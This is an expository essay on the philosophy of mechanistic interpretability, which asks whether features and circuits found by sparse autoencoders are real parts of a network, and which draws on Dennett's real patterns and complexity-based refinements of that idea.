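# Whether interpretability features and circuits are real parts of a neural network

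## What interpretability finds in a neural network, and what is in dispute

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of AI research that tries to explain how a trained neural network gets from its input to its output. Researchers describe the network in terms of features and circuits. A feature is a property that the network represents, such as "this text is in Korean" or "this line of code contains a bug". A circuit is a group of connected components that together carry out a task. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) sets out the assumptions that many researchers informally work from: networks encode internal variables in their activations, successive layers combine these variables in structured circuits, and the circuits implement algorithms that people can at least partly understand.

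Engineers choose a neural network's architecture, and a training procedure sets its numbers. Researchers then describe the trained network in terms of features and circuits, which nobody designed. These may be parts of the network, as a valve is part of an engine, or they may be convenient names for the way many numbers interact. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) asked whether models are in some fundamental sense composed of features or whether features are "just a convenient post-hoc description". They did not take a side, but they thought that finding similar features in separately trained models was evidence that features have some existence beyond any one model.

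### Weights, neurons and activations

A neural network is a long calculation on lists of numbers. Its smallest unit, the neuron, multiplies each number it receives by a weight, adds the products and a constant (the bias), and passes the sum through a simple non-linear function. A common choice is ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. Neurons that process the same input in parallel form a layer, and the output of one layer is the input of the next. Training adjusts the weights, which then stay fixed. A large language model has billions of them.

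Activations are the numbers that a layer computes for a given input, so they change with every input. Together they form a vector, which can be pictured as a point in a space with one dimension per number. A layer of 512 neurons gives a point in a 512-dimensional space. A direction in this space specifies the proportions in which to combine the neurons, some of which can be negative.

Most language models are transformers. Text enters as tokens (words or pieces of words), and the network assigns each token a vector. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2024) describes the vector's path through the network as a "residual stream" that each block reads from and adds its result to. A block contains attention heads and a multilayer perceptron (MLP). An attention head moves information between tokens. For each token, it computes how much weight to give the other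 tokens available to it, then brings over a mixture of their information based on those weights. The MLP consists of ordinary neurons and works on each token separately. After the last block, the network converts the vector into a probability for every possible next token.

The weights and the input together determine every activation and every output. Millière and Buckner grant that a description at this level could in principle be complete, but they think it is useless for explaining what a network does in a specific context. Researchers therefore look for larger units.

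Individual neurons turned out to be poor units for interpreting a network, because many are "polysemantic", meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. Bricken and colleagues describe a neuron in an image classifier that responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars, and another in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. Anthropic's *Interpretability info sheet* compares neurons to letters of the alphabet, which, with a few exceptions, have meaning only in combination.

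### Features and superposition

Properties that do not line up with single neurons may line up with combinations of neurons. According to the linear representation hypothesis, features correspond to directions in activation space, and a feature is more strongly present the further the activation vector extends along its direction. Looking at single coordinates of the residual stream would make little sense in any case, because an engineer could rotate the whole space, undo the rotation in the weights that follow, and have the same model with different coordinates.

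*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) finds that researchers use the word "feature" for individual neurons, directions, entries in a learned dictionary and nodes of a circuit. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, point to another ambiguity. "Feature" can mean the thing inside the model that carries information, which philosophers call the vehicle, or what the information is about, which they call the content. When a direction in activation space represents the Golden Gate Bridge, the direction is the vehicle and the bridge is the content. People who ask whether a feature is a real part of a network must mean the vehicle, because the bridge itself is not in the network.

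A space of 512 dimensions can have at most 512 directions at right angles to one another, and a language model would plausibly benefit from representing far more properties than that. According to the superposition hypothesis, networks represent more features than they have dimensions by using directions that are not quite at right angles. On this account, features interfere slightly with one another, but the interference is tolerable because most features are absent most of the time.

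The smallest good example has three features and two dimensions. Take three arrows of length 1 in a plane, at 120 degrees to one another:

$$w_1 = (1,\,0), \quad w_2 = \left(-\tfrac{1}{2},\,\tfrac{\sqrt{3}}{2}\right), \quad w_3 = \left(-\tfrac{1}{2},\,-\tfrac{\sqrt{3}}{2}\right)$$

The dot product of two vectors measures how far one extends along the other, and here it is −0.5 for every pair. If only the first feature is present, at strength 1, the layer holds the vector $w_1$. The features are read back by taking the dot product of this vector with each arrow, which gives 1, −0.5 and −0.5. ReLU turns the negative values into zero and leaves 1, 0, 0, which are the original strengths of the three features. This works for any of the three features when it is present alone, at any strength, so two numbers can store three features.

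The read-out becomes inaccurate when features occur together. If the first and second are both present at strength 1, the layer holds $w_1 + w_2$ and the read-out is 0.5, 0.5, 0, which gives the right features at half their strength. If all three are present at strength 1, the arrows cancel and the read-out is 0, 0, 0. How much this matters depends on how often features occur together. If each feature is present on one input in twenty, independently of the others, then exactly one is present on about 13.5% of inputs and two or more on about 0.7%.

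*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) showed that networks can learn to store more features than they have dimensions. The networks compressed a list of artificial features $x$ into a smaller vector $h = Wx$ and were trained to reconstruct it as $x' = \text{ReLU}(W^{\top}h + b)$. When five features were compressed into two dimensions and were nearly always present, the trained network kept the two most important features at right angles and dropped the other three. When the features were rare and equally important, it kept all five, arranged as a regular pentagon. Larger networks arranged features in opposed pairs, triangles and tetrahedra. A linear network, with no ReLU, never did better by storing more features than it had dimensions, which shows how much superposition depends on the ReLU removing negative interference.

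Elhage and colleagues call superposition the "ground truth" of these small models, rather than an after-the-fact interpretation. They could say so because they had made the inputs themselves and knew what the features were. Nobody has a list of the features for a language model trained on ordinary text, and Elhage and colleagues said it was very unclear what carries over to real networks.

Researchers have not settled how to define a feature when there is no list of features. Bereska and Gavves (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety*, offer two definitions. The first says features are the units of representation that cannot be broken down into simpler independent factors. The second says they are what a network would ideally assign to individual neurons if it had enough neurons. Elhage and colleagues had something close to the second in mind. The second definition is odd if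 features are parts of a network, because it defines the features of an actual network in terms of a larger network that does not exist.

### Sparse autoencoders and the Golden Gate Bridge

To find feature directions in a real network, researchers commonly use a sparse autoencoder, or SAE. This is a second network, which they train on the activations of the first. It takes an activation vector $x$, converts it into a much longer list of numbers of which nearly all are zero, and rebuilds $x$ from that list. In the version that Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, used, the encoder computes a number for each entry $i$ in the list:

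$$f_i(x) = \text{ReLU}(e_i \cdot x + c_i)$$

Here $e_i$ is a vector of learned weights and $c_i$ a learned bias. The decoder then adds up directions, each in the amount the encoder gave:

$$\hat{x} = b + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i$$

The vectors $d_i$ are the SAE's dictionary of directions in activation space, and $b$ is another bias. Training looks for the weights, directions and biases that make the following loss small, averaged over many activations:

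$$L = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x)\, \lVert d_i \rVert$$

The left-hand term is the reconstruction error. The right-hand term penalizes every active entry in proportion to its strength, and researchers choose the constant $\lambda$ to set the size of the penalty. The penalty includes the length of $d_i$ because training could otherwise reduce it just by making every $f_i$ tiny and every $d_i$ long.

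Each entry in such a dictionary is called a latent. Templeton and colleagues call all their entries features, but "latent" is more cautious because it leaves open whether an entry matches anything the network uses. Training does not guarantee a match, because the loss rewards reconstructing activations accurately using few latents and does not depend on what the network later does with those activations. Bricken and colleagues saw this as an advantage, because a latent's effect on the network's output can then serve as a separate check.

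In 2024 Templeton and colleagues applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, then one of Anthropic's commercial language models. They trained three SAEs, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents, on the residual stream halfway through the network. On average, fewer than 300 latents were active on each token, and the reconstructions accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations. In the largest SAE, about 65% of the latents were dead, meaning they were never active in a sample of ten million tokens.

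One famous latent in the largest dictionary had essentially all of its strongest activations on references to the Golden Gate Bridge. When Templeton and colleagues gave the model the opening sentence of the Wikipedia article on the bridge in other languages, including Chinese, Japanese, Russian and Greek, this latent had the highest average activation of all each time. It also responded to photographs of the bridge, although they had trained the SAE on text alone. They had another model, Claude 3 Opus, rate about a thousand passages on which the latent was active. The strong activations fitted the description well, and the weak ones less so, extending to other San Francisco landmarks and other bridges. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, a LessWrong post, warns that most of the time when the latent is active the text has nothing to do with the Golden Gate Bridge, so a name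 taken from the strongest examples gives a false sense of security.

Templeton and colleagues then used steering, which means adding to or fixing the strength of a direction while the network runs, to change its output. When they held the bridge latent at ten times its highest natural value, the model began to describe itself in conversation as the Golden Gate Bridge. Anthropic put a steered version online for 24 hours. Anthropic's *Golden Gate Claude* reports that this version would recommend driving across the bridge and paying the toll when asked how to spend ten dollars, and that it responded to a request for a love story with one about a car that could not wait to cross the bridge on a foggy day.

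Another experiment in the same paper is perhaps better evidence, because the intervention changed more than the subject the model talked about. One latent was active on code that performs addition. The researchers showed the model a function that multiplies two numbers and asked for its output on 1 and 2. Normally the model answered 2. With the addition latent held at five times its maximum activation, the model answered 3 and explained that the function returns the sum.

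These latents are not simply individual neurons. In a random sample from the smallest dictionary, 82% of latents had no correlation above 0.3 with any neuron in any earlier layer. The bridge latent is also not typical. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports that just under half of the units seem interpretable, and notes that Claude itself did the interpreting. Templeton and colleagues say in their abstract that they lack rigorous methods for judging whether their features faithfully capture what the model computes.

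### Circuits, ablation and patching

A feature is a candidate for what a network represents, and a circuit is a candidate for how it computes. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) gives the current definition of a circuit as a subgraph of the network's computational graph, in which arrows show the flow of information. The nodes are either components of the architecture, such as attention heads, or representational units, such as features. When the nodes are features, researchers usually build the graph with a sparse autoencoder (SAE). The circuit is then strictly part of a model of the network, and that model reconstructs the network's activations with some error.

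The standard example is the induction head, which continues a sequence by finding an earlier match. Millière and Buckner illustrate it with a text that contains "the cat sat on the mat" and later "The cat". At the second "cat", the head attends to the word that followed the first and raises the probability of "sat". *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) finds the strongest evidence for the whole approach in narrow cases like this one and a circuit that picks the right name to finish a sentence.

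Researchers test whether a proposed circuit produces a behaviour by intervening on it. In ablation, they remove a component's activation and check what the network can no longer do. In patching, they replace a component's activation with the value it had on another input and check whether the behaviour changes to match that input. In Millière and Buckner's example, a researcher runs a model on "The capital of France is", stores the activations, and then runs it on "The capital of Germany is" with one component's activation replaced by the stored one. If the answer moves from "Berlin" towards "Paris", that component carried information the answer depends on.

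### Three questions under one name

People who disagree over whether features are real are often not answering the same question.

One worry is that the pattern may come from the interpretability tool and not from the network. The software engineer Sean Goedecke, in *AI interpretability has the same problems as philosophy of mind*, writes that he cannot read German well enough to recognise a verb. Yet a mind-reader who knew German could find a pattern in his brain that occurs whenever he sees a German verb, by combining his reactions to the shapes of the letters. The knowledge of German would all be in the mind-reader. Researchers know about this problem and deliberately keep their tools weak. Bricken and colleagues preferred an SAE to more powerful methods partly because those might recover features that the model itself cannot access. Dennett's test, which counts a pattern as real if it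 allows a shorter description of the data, helps with the question of whether there is a pattern but not with the other two questions.

A pattern can be real without being a part of anything. The average height of a class of schoolchildren, for example, rises over the year, and a teacher can change it by moving a child to another class, but the average is not one of the things in the room. Attention heads look like parts, since each has its own weights and an engineer can say which they are. The bridge direction, by contrast, has no coordinates of its own. It is a mixture of the numbers in the residual stream, and thousands of other directions are different mixtures of the same numbers. Whether the bridge direction can count as a part of the network depends on what it takes for several things to make up one whole, a relation philosophers call composition.

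The disagreement is over whether a feature does anything beyond what the weights and activations already do. Steering seems to show that it does, since researchers turned up a bridge feature and got a story about a bridge. But they did this by changing the activations, and the network then multiplied and added as it always does. Someone with all the weights and the altered activations could have worked out the story without knowing about a bridge feature. Millière and Buckner adopt an account of causation on which one thing directly causes another if some intervention on the first would change the second while everything else is held fixed. A direction in activation space seems like it could pass this test, but it might pass without being a cause over and above the numbers. Some patterns fail even this test. In Millière and Buckner's example, a good enough instrument might read a word off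 the ripples from block letters thrown into a pond, though the pond makes no use of the word.

### Three positions

Component realism holds that a feature or circuit is a part of the network with its own causal role, which researchers discover rather than impose. *The strong feature hypothesis could be wrong*, an essay on the Alignment Forum, describes the strongest form of this view, which predicts that a large enough catalogue of features would completely describe the model. Someone who believes this expects an SAE trained from a different random start to find the same directions, and a larger SAE to add missing features while keeping the earlier ones. On this view, if two good methods disagree, at least one is mistaken. In "feature splitting", a larger dictionary has several narrow latents in place of one broad one. A component realist will also regard this as a defect of the tool, or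 as a sign that the broad latent was never a proper unit.

According to pattern realism, a feature exists because describing the network in terms of it predicts and compresses the network's behaviour, whether or not it is also a part of the network. *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (2026), a reply to critics in a debate about linguistic structure in minds and networks, states the central idea that a pattern can be explanatory even when it does not map neatly onto any single mechanism in the system. A new decomposition that differs from the old one is therefore not a problem by itself. A coarse dictionary and a fine one might both be good, like maps at two scales. But a pattern realist expects a decomposition to give more information about the network's behaviour than it takes to write the decomposition down. If it does not, it describes no real pattern, however suggestive its labels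 are.

On the label view, "the Golden Gate Bridge feature" is only a name for a stable pattern of interaction among weights and activations. Someone who holds this view can accept that steering works, but thinks that once all the interactions are accounted for, the name refers to nothing further. They expect the boundaries between latents to shift with the dictionary size, the sparsity penalty and the training text, all of which people choose. They attribute agreement between two SAEs to steady underlying interactions and similar methods, and when two SAEs disagree, they think there may be no fact about which one found the true features.

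Not all published arguments fit into one of these camps. Williams and colleagues reject what they call the assumption of the One True Decomposition, and would judge a decomposition by how well it serves understanding, prediction and intervention for a given purpose. They therefore disagree with the bold form of component realism. But they also say that a mechanistic approach need not treat lower-level mechanisms as more real than higher-level ones, which a defender of the label view could hardly accept.

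## Dennett's test for when a pattern is real

Pattern realism takes its test from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's *Real Patterns* (1991), which is about beliefs. Dennett began by observing that people predict one another very well by talking about beliefs and desires. Anyone can tell that a person will duck if you throw a brick at them, but it would be hopeless to work this out from the light that reaches the eye and the signals that travel along the nerves. Philosophers still disagreed about whether beliefs exist, and most assumed that the answer had to be a plain yes or no. Dennett wanted a position in between, which he called mild realism.

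Dennett had already compared beliefs to centres of gravity. A centre of gravity is a mathematical point, so nobody could find it by cutting an object open, but physicists use it constantly. He contrasted it with the centre of the smallest sphere that would hold all the socks he had ever lost, which is just as well defined but useless. He needed a way to tell good abstractions from useless ones, and he thought the idea of a pattern would provide it.

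### The bar code in bits

Dennett printed six black-and-white pictures, which he called frames. Each has ten rows of ninety dots, and each row alternates ten black dots with ten white ones, which makes five black squares with white gaps between them. He named this pattern "bar code". The program that made the frames also added random noise, ranging from almost none to so much that nobody could tell the frame from pure noise.

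He then imagined sending a frame to someone. The sender can always send the dots one at a time, which takes one bit per dot, or 900 bits for the frame. Dennett calls this the bit map. If the frame contains bars, the sender can instead describe the bars and list the dots that break the pattern. On Dennett's test, a pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than the bit map, "whether or not anyone can concoct it".

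To see how much the bars save, suppose that noise flips each dot independently with probability $p$, and that the receiver already knows $p$ and the layout of the bars. The sender only has to say which dots the noise flipped. The most efficient code spends $\log_2(1/q)$ bits on an event of probability $q$, so the average cost per dot, in bits, is

$$H(p) = p\log_2\frac{1}{p} + (1-p)\log_2\frac{1}{1-p}$$

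At 10% noise, a flipped dot takes 3.32 bits to encode and an unflipped one takes 0.15. The average is 0.469 bits per dot, or 422 bits for the frame.

| Chance that noise flips a dot | Bits to correct 900 dots | Bits saved against the bit map |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 73 | 827 |
| 10% | 422 | 478 |
| 25% | 730 | 170 |
| 50% | 900 | 0 |

These savings depend on an efficient code. Dennett's own example lists the exceptions by number ("dots 57, 88"), and each number takes almost 10 bits because it must pick out one dot in 900. The list takes about 88 bits at 1% noise, 883 at 10% and 2,200 at 25%. By this method, the two of Dennett's frames with 25% noise would not contain a real pattern, though anyone can see the bars. This is why it matters that his definition covers descriptions nobody has thought of yet.

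The sender must also describe the bars. If this takes 50 bits, the whole description stops saving bits once noise flips about 36% of the dots, even though a faint trace of the bars remains. In a frame of 9,000 dots, the whole description would still save bits until noise flipped about 46% of them. Whether a faint pattern passes the test therefore depends partly on how much data there is.

Image files similarly compress less as noise increases. Geometry Matters reproduces a test by the philosopher Tyler Millhouse on six checkerboard images with increasing noise, each 65 KB before compression. From least to most noisy, the compressed files were 1, 19, 30, 46, 58 and 65 KB.

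Dennett thinks people can easily miss a real pattern. If someone cut a noisy frame into groups of four dots and wrote each group as a single symbol, readers would not see the bars, because groups of four do not line up with runs of ten. Creatures with other senses or interests might notice patterns that people cannot, and Dennett holds that these patterns would be there even before anyone noticed them.

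### Two people who profit from different patterns

Dennett imagines two people, Jones and Brown, who bet on the next dot in a series. Jones uses the bar code pattern and allows for a fairly high error rate. Brown uses a more complicated pattern that captures some order in what Jones treats as noise, so he makes fewer mistakes. Brown tells Jones that the simple pattern is a mere appearance. Jones answers that he is getting just as rich, because his pattern is easier to calculate and he can place more bets.

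Suppose Jones is wrong about 25% of the dots and Brown about 5%. Correcting Jones's errors over 900 dots takes 730 bits, and correcting Brown's takes 258. If Brown's pattern takes 472 more bits to state than Jones's, the two full descriptions are equally long. If the difference is smaller, Brown has the shorter description of the frame. Dennett still counts Jones's pattern as real in that case, because both descriptions are shorter than the bit map. Which pattern a person should use depends on how serious errors would be and how much calculation the person can do.

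People also want different amounts of detail from a description. They may want every dot, or only that the frame is bar code with 25% noise, or just that it is bar code. Two frames with different dots flipped contain the same pattern for someone who cares only about the amount of noise. The Bactra Review's *Brainchildren* points out that reproducing the statistics of a signal is easier than reproducing the signal itself. A record of a thousand coin tosses can't be compressed, but anyone can produce another record like it by tossing a coin.

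### Gliders in the Game of Life

Dennett uses the Game of Life, invented by the mathematician John Conway, to move from patterns of dots to minds. The game runs in steps on a grid of square cells, each either on or off. Every cell has eight neighbours. If exactly two are on, the cell stays as it is. If exactly three are on, the cell will be on at the next step. Otherwise it will be off. This rule determines everything that happens on the grid.

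Some arrangements of cells last, such as the glider, which consists of five cells that are on. It changes shape at each step, and after four steps it returns to its original shape, one cell further along a diagonal. The cells themselves never move, and within a few steps the glider occupies entirely different ones. Yet people who know the game speak of gliders that travel and of "eaters" that destroy a glider in four steps. Thinking in these terms, they can predict what large arrangements will do without calculating every cell. They are sometimes wrong, because a few stray cells can break a glider.

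One could in principle build a universal computer out of gliders and similar objects, on a grid of roughly ten trillion cells, and have it play chess against itself. An observer who did not know this would see a haze of dots, but one who did could predict a later state of the grid by asking what a good chess move would be. Dennett compares this second observer to someone who predicts a person's behaviour from their beliefs. In both cases there is far too much fine detail to calculate, and the higher-level description gives good but fallible predictions.

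### From Fodor to Churchland, and from beliefs to features

Dennett orders five views of belief from most to least realist. Jerry Fodor's is the most realist. He thought that beliefs are structures in the brain, written in an inner "language of thought". On this view, the pattern that people notice in behaviour is real only if a cleaner version of it exists inside the head, overlaid with slips and distractions. Dennett made his frames this way, with a program that started from perfect bars and then added noise.

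Dennett replied with a second set of frames. He scattered black dots most thickly around five evenly spaced positions. He then repeatedly picked a random vertical strip three dots high and changed all its dots to the strip's majority colour. This produced bars with fairly sharp edges, although no step specified an edge. The edges are slightly misplaced more often than in the first set, so a careful observer could tell the two processes apart. Dennett still thinks it can be sensible to describe both sets as bar code.

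A feature in a neural network might be a distinct item that the network computes with, or a regularity that emerges from many small interactions. Either could pass Dennett's test, but Fodor and a component realist would accept only the distinct item.

Dennett places Donald Davidson next to Fodor. Davidson thought that two different accounts of a person's beliefs could both be right in the way that 32° Fahrenheit and 0° Celsius are both right. Dennett thinks this comparison understates the possible conflict, because two good accounts of one person can lead to different predictions, while equivalent Fahrenheit and Celsius readings always describe the same temperature. He imagines that Brown and Jones have each followed a woman called Ella for years and predict her equally well overall, but Brown expects her to kill herself and Jones does not. If she does, Jones can put his mistake down to noise,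 as Brown did when he was wrong about what she would order in a restaurant. Dennett accepts that an interpreter who has to invent ever stranger excuses is wrong. But he thinks two accounts could do equally well in the long run and still conflict on important cases, with no further fact to make one of them the true account. This is the main difference between his mild realism and Davidson's view.

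Richard Rorty thought the pattern exists only in the eyes of the people who see it. Dennett replies that astrology also offers its followers an elaborate system of patterns, but nobody has got rich by betting on them, only by selling them. Paul Churchland went furthest, denying that beliefs exist and expecting neuroscience to find a much better pattern. Dennett calls this expectation a hunch. Neuroscience will explain some of what looks like noise in talk about beliefs, but a description nearly as long as the bit map would be too cumbersome to replace the simple one.

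Dennett also argues that patterns of this sort have effects. In his view, anyone who finds a predictive pattern has thereby found a causal power, a difference in the world that they could test by changing it and watching the result. His example is a sign reading "Free Lunch", which will draw a larger crowd in New York than in Tokyo. The sign's meaning predicts the size of the crowd much better than its colour or typeface does.

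Goedecke applies this range of views to interpretability, listing four positions on the concepts that researchers find in AI models. The first is that the concepts correspond one to one to something in the weights. The second is that they don't, but are still real enough because they help people predict and control the model. The third is that only their usefulness matters, so it is a mistake to ask whether they are real. The fourth is that they are not real, and later research will uncover how models actually work. Goedecke is less willing than Dennett to dismiss the fourth position, because interpretability is so young that its leading theory could change within a year or two.

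He reduces Dennett's five positions to four by treating Davidson's and Dennett's as one. This hides a disagreement that matters for interpretability, about rival descriptions that both work. Suppose two sparse autoencoders (SAEs) give different dictionaries for the same layer, and both predict the network's behaviour well. On Davidson's view, the dictionaries should be translations of each other. Dennett allows for a case in which they are not translations and neither is the correct one.

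### Kolmogorov complexity and stricter definitions

Dennett took his definition of randomness from the mathematician Gregory Chaitin, who had developed it independently of Andrey Kolmogorov and Ray Solomonoff. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string $S$, written $K(S)$, is the length of the shortest program that prints $S$. A very short program can print "01" half a million times, so that string has low complexity. A record of a million fair coin tosses almost certainly has no program much shorter than itself. No method can calculate $K$ for every string. Finding a short program proves that a string has a pattern, but failing to find one does not prove that it has none.

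Two further quantities make it possible to say what a particular pattern contributes. The conditional complexity $K(S|T)$ is the length of the shortest program that prints $S$ when it can use $T$ as an input. The information that $T$ carries about $S$ is the saving this brings:

$$I(S:T) = K(S) - K(S|T)$$

Dennett's definition leaves open what the patterns in a data set are, how many there are and whether some merely repeat others. The philosophers James Ladyman and Don Ross tried to answer this in their 2007 book *Every Thing Must Go*. According to them, a pattern $P$ is real if and only if it meets two conditions:

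1. $P$ is projectible.
2. $P$ has a model that carries information about some pattern $D$, in an encoding with less logical depth than the bit map of $D$, and no physically possible device could project $D$ by computing information about another real pattern with less logical depth than $P$.

To project something is to calculate it from something else, as an astronomer calculates a planet's future position from the current positions of the planets. A projectible pattern lets one do this for many cases that nobody has observed yet. The logical depth of a string is the number of steps its shortest program takes to produce it. The rest of the second condition is meant to make a real pattern indispensable, so that no simpler pattern could replace it. Ladyman's later chapter *Patterns All The Way Up* turns the idea into a general account of existence, on which to exist is to be a real pattern.

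*Real patterns and indispensability*, by Suñé and Martínez, shows that the definition does not quite do what it was meant to do. They first restate it in terms of Kolmogorov complexity: $P$ is real if there is a data set $D$ such that $I(D:P) > 0$ and there is no $Q$ with $K(D|Q) = 0$ and $K(Q) < K(P)$. In other words, $P$ carries some information about $D$, and nothing simpler than $P$ fully determines $D$.

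They then take three random strings, $A_1$, $A_2$ and $A_3$, of 200 megabytes each, and join them into a 600-megabyte string $A$. The data set $D$ is two copies of $A$. A program that outputs $D$ needs about 600 megabytes, because it has to contain $A$ once. A program that can use $A_1$ as an input needs only about 400, so the definition correctly counts $A_1$ as a real pattern. Now let $Q$ be $A_1$ followed by 200 megabytes of unrelated noise. $Q$ saves as much as $A_1$ does, since a program can ignore the second half. $Q$ also meets the other condition, because nothing shorter than about 600 megabytes encodes all of $D$ and $Q$ is only 400 megabytes long. The definition therefore counts $Q$ as real, even though half of it is noise unrelated to $D$.

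To exclude such cases, Suñé and Martínez compare patterns directly. They call a pattern $Q$ dispensable for $D$ if there is another pattern $P$ such that

$$K(D|P,Q) = K(D|P) \quad\text{and}\quad K(P) < K(Q)$$

This means that someone who already has $P$ gains nothing from $Q$, and $P$ is simpler. A pattern is real if, for at least one data set, it carries information and is not dispensable. The definition now excludes $Q$, because $A_1$ makes it dispensable. But $A$ and $A_1$ both still count as real, because $A$ is not simpler than $A_1$, and $A_1$ leaves out most of what $A$ contains. The definition therefore excludes padded patterns while allowing both a large pattern and a smaller one inside it to be real.

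Suñé and Martínez admit that their account has a large gap. Anyone can write out a random string twice and call the result a data set, and the string will then count as a real pattern. They conclude that the data must come from actual research on the world, and leave it to others to say exactly what that requires.

Millhouse worries about a different kind of cheating, in which the interpreter supplies the pattern. In *Really Real Patterns* (2022), he treats interpreting a physical system as having a pattern as a matter of finding a rule that faithfully translates the system's states into that pattern. The longer a program has to be to carry out the translation, the less real the pattern is. The Santa Fe Institute, where Millhouse was then a researcher, illustrates this with an experiment in which scientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and found a signal that correlated with taking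 another's point of view. They did this to warn colleagues against reading too much into brain scans.

Goedecke gives a simpler example, an endless row of zeros that "contains" every prime number if one picks out the right positions. All the information is in the rule for picking positions, and a program for that rule would have to compute the primes itself. Under Millhouse's criterion, this program counts against the pattern. The criterion gives a precise reason why interpretability researchers tend to distrust powerful probes, since a pattern found by a probe that needs a long program may come from the probe rather than the network.

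### The choice of reference machine

A program's length depends on the language it is written in, so $K$ is always relative to some universal machine, meaning a computer that can run any program. In *Composition as pattern*, a defence of the pattern approach, Petersen (2018) gives a short proof that every finite string longer than one bit is compressible on some such machine. For example, one can modify an ordinary universal machine to compress 900 dots of pure noise. If the input begins with 1, the new machine prints the 900 dots, which are stored inside it. If the input begins with 0, it drops the 0 and runs the rest as the ordinary machine would. The new machine can still run every program, and it compresses the noise to a single bit.

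Dennett had already addressed a cruder version of this trick, in which someone names his frames A to F and sends one letter instead of 900 bits. He replied that a system of description has to work for every possible frame, and that names for all of them would have to be as long as the bit map. His reply does not rule out Petersen's machine, which can print every possible frame and needs only one extra bit for the others.

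Petersen gives two main answers. First, he thinks a small machine is more natural than one with a long string wired into it, and he cites the standard textbook, which recommends any universal machine whose number of states multiplied by its number of symbols is below 30. Second, he notes that any two ordinary universal machines can simulate each other, so their measures of complexity differ by at most a constant, the length of the program one needs to simulate the other. He compares this to velocity, which is always relative to something, though people rarely need to say that they mean the ground.

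The constant is negligible only when there is a lot of data. A program that imitates another machine might take several thousand bits, which is more than Dennett's whole frame contains. For the machine with the stored picture, the constant is about as large as the picture. So for a small data set, Petersen has to rely on his preference for small machines. Interpretability researchers usually record many millions of activations, so a few thousand bits matter little, as long as nobody designs the machine around the data.

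### Shorter descriptions and quicker calculations

Millhouse raises another objection in *Compressibility and the Reality of Patterns* (2021). He grants that compressible data contain a pattern, but questions whether this supports high-level models in the way Dennett thought. Dennett treated high-level models, which are much simpler than low-level ones, as compressed versions of a system's fine-grained behaviour. Millhouse argues that this does not fit the practice of data science, and that the mismatch weakens the traditional argument for real patterns. He thinks defenders of real patterns need to revise their research programme, not abandon it.

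In the Game of Life, a simple high-level model can fail to shorten a low-level record. On a grid of about a million cells, specifying the location of one cell takes 20 bits. Listing the five cells of a lone glider therefore takes about 100 bits, while giving its position and which of its 16 forms it has takes 24, so the glider shortens the description of a single moment. Describing the glider's motion doesn't further shorten a record of the next thousand steps, because the starting grid and the rule already determine all of them. It does save the work of applying the rule to a million cells a thousand times. Dennett treats both kinds of saving as compression, and his chess example is mainly about saving work.

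A neural network's weights and inputs determine its activations, so someone who has both can recompute every activation without a list of features. The list might still let someone without the weights record the activations more compactly, or help someone with the weights predict the network's behaviour faster. These are different benefits, so anyone who claims that features are real patterns has to say which one they mean.

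One reply is to count calculation time as well as length. Ladyman and Ross did this by using logical depth, and Petersen is open to doing the same. Another is to give up on reproducing every detail and ask how well a short description preserves what matters for some purpose. Dennett already allowed for this when he let a sender report only the amount of noise, but then whether a pattern counts as real depends on what people want to know.

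### McAllister's argument that every pattern is real

*Is Any Pattern Nonreal?* (McAllister, 2026) makes the most radical objection. It starts from the fact that any data set can be written as a pattern plus a remainder. If $E$ is the data and $A$ is any string of the same length, then $E = A + R_A$, where $R_A$ is whatever is left after subtracting $A$. The same data are also $B + R_B$, $C + R_C$ and so on without end. Scientists use such decompositions, for example when they study measurements of sea level. They find a bulge of about 20 kilometres at the equator, which they attribute to the Earth's rotation. They also find broad hills and valleys caused by uneven gravity, such as a difference of some 150 metres between Iceland and Sri Lanka, and local differences due to tides, currents and wind. Someone studying the bulge treats everything else as noise.

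McAllister asks what criterion could separate the patterns that correspond to structures in the world from those that do not. He requires that the criterion not presuppose which structures exist or depend on anyone's choices. He thinks projectibility fails as a criterion. A pattern found in old data will also be present in new data with some amount of noise, and if that amount goes up, we have only learned that the pattern is noisier than we thought. Calling the pattern unreal for that reason would set an arbitrary limit on noise.

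McAllister argues against compression by describing an experiment in which a real structure causes pattern $P$, while a bogus pattern $Q$ has no cause. At first $P$ gives the shortest description of the data. The experimenter then changes the other causes at work until the noise around $P$ takes a form that $Q$ happens to describe better. The structure behind $P$ is still there and still has its effect, but $Q$ now does better on the compression test. McAllister concludes that the test depends too much on the noise and too little on the pattern. He thinks we should accept that all patterns are real, because the world causes all the data, and so some part of the world must cause any component we pick out. Noise often turns out to be informative. Astronomers once ignored the marks that atmospheric ozone left on their records of starlight, and another researcher later used those marks to study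 how ozone levels had changed over the twentieth century.

Some critics invent perverse examples that meet the definition of a pattern. Andersen (2024) argues in *Pattern Ontologies At Work* that these critics misunderstand the definition, which is not meant to decide by itself which examples are worth taking seriously.

Counting bits also gives a reply. As McAllister says, one can write a nearly clean frame from Dennett's set as a string of 900 random dots plus a remainder. But the random string takes about 900 bits to state and about 900 more to correct, whereas the bar code and its corrections take little over 100. This difference does not depend on anyone's taste or on a conventional limit on noise, because the natural limit is the point at which a description is no longer shorter than listing the dots. McAllister's inference from the whole to its components is also doubtful. A measurement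 of 5 equals 7 minus 2, but it does not follow that something in the world contributed the 7.

McAllister's experiment with $P$ and $Q$ is harder to answer. It shows that the best compression of a data set need not match the causes that produced the data. Dennett can accept this because he speaks of patterns in data and never claimed that each has its own cause. Component realists cannot accept it as easily. An activation vector can also be split into a sum in infinitely many ways, and they want to know which split matches the network's own causes. A short description of the activations is some evidence about that, but McAllister's example shows that it can mislead.

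### Degrees, rivals and parts

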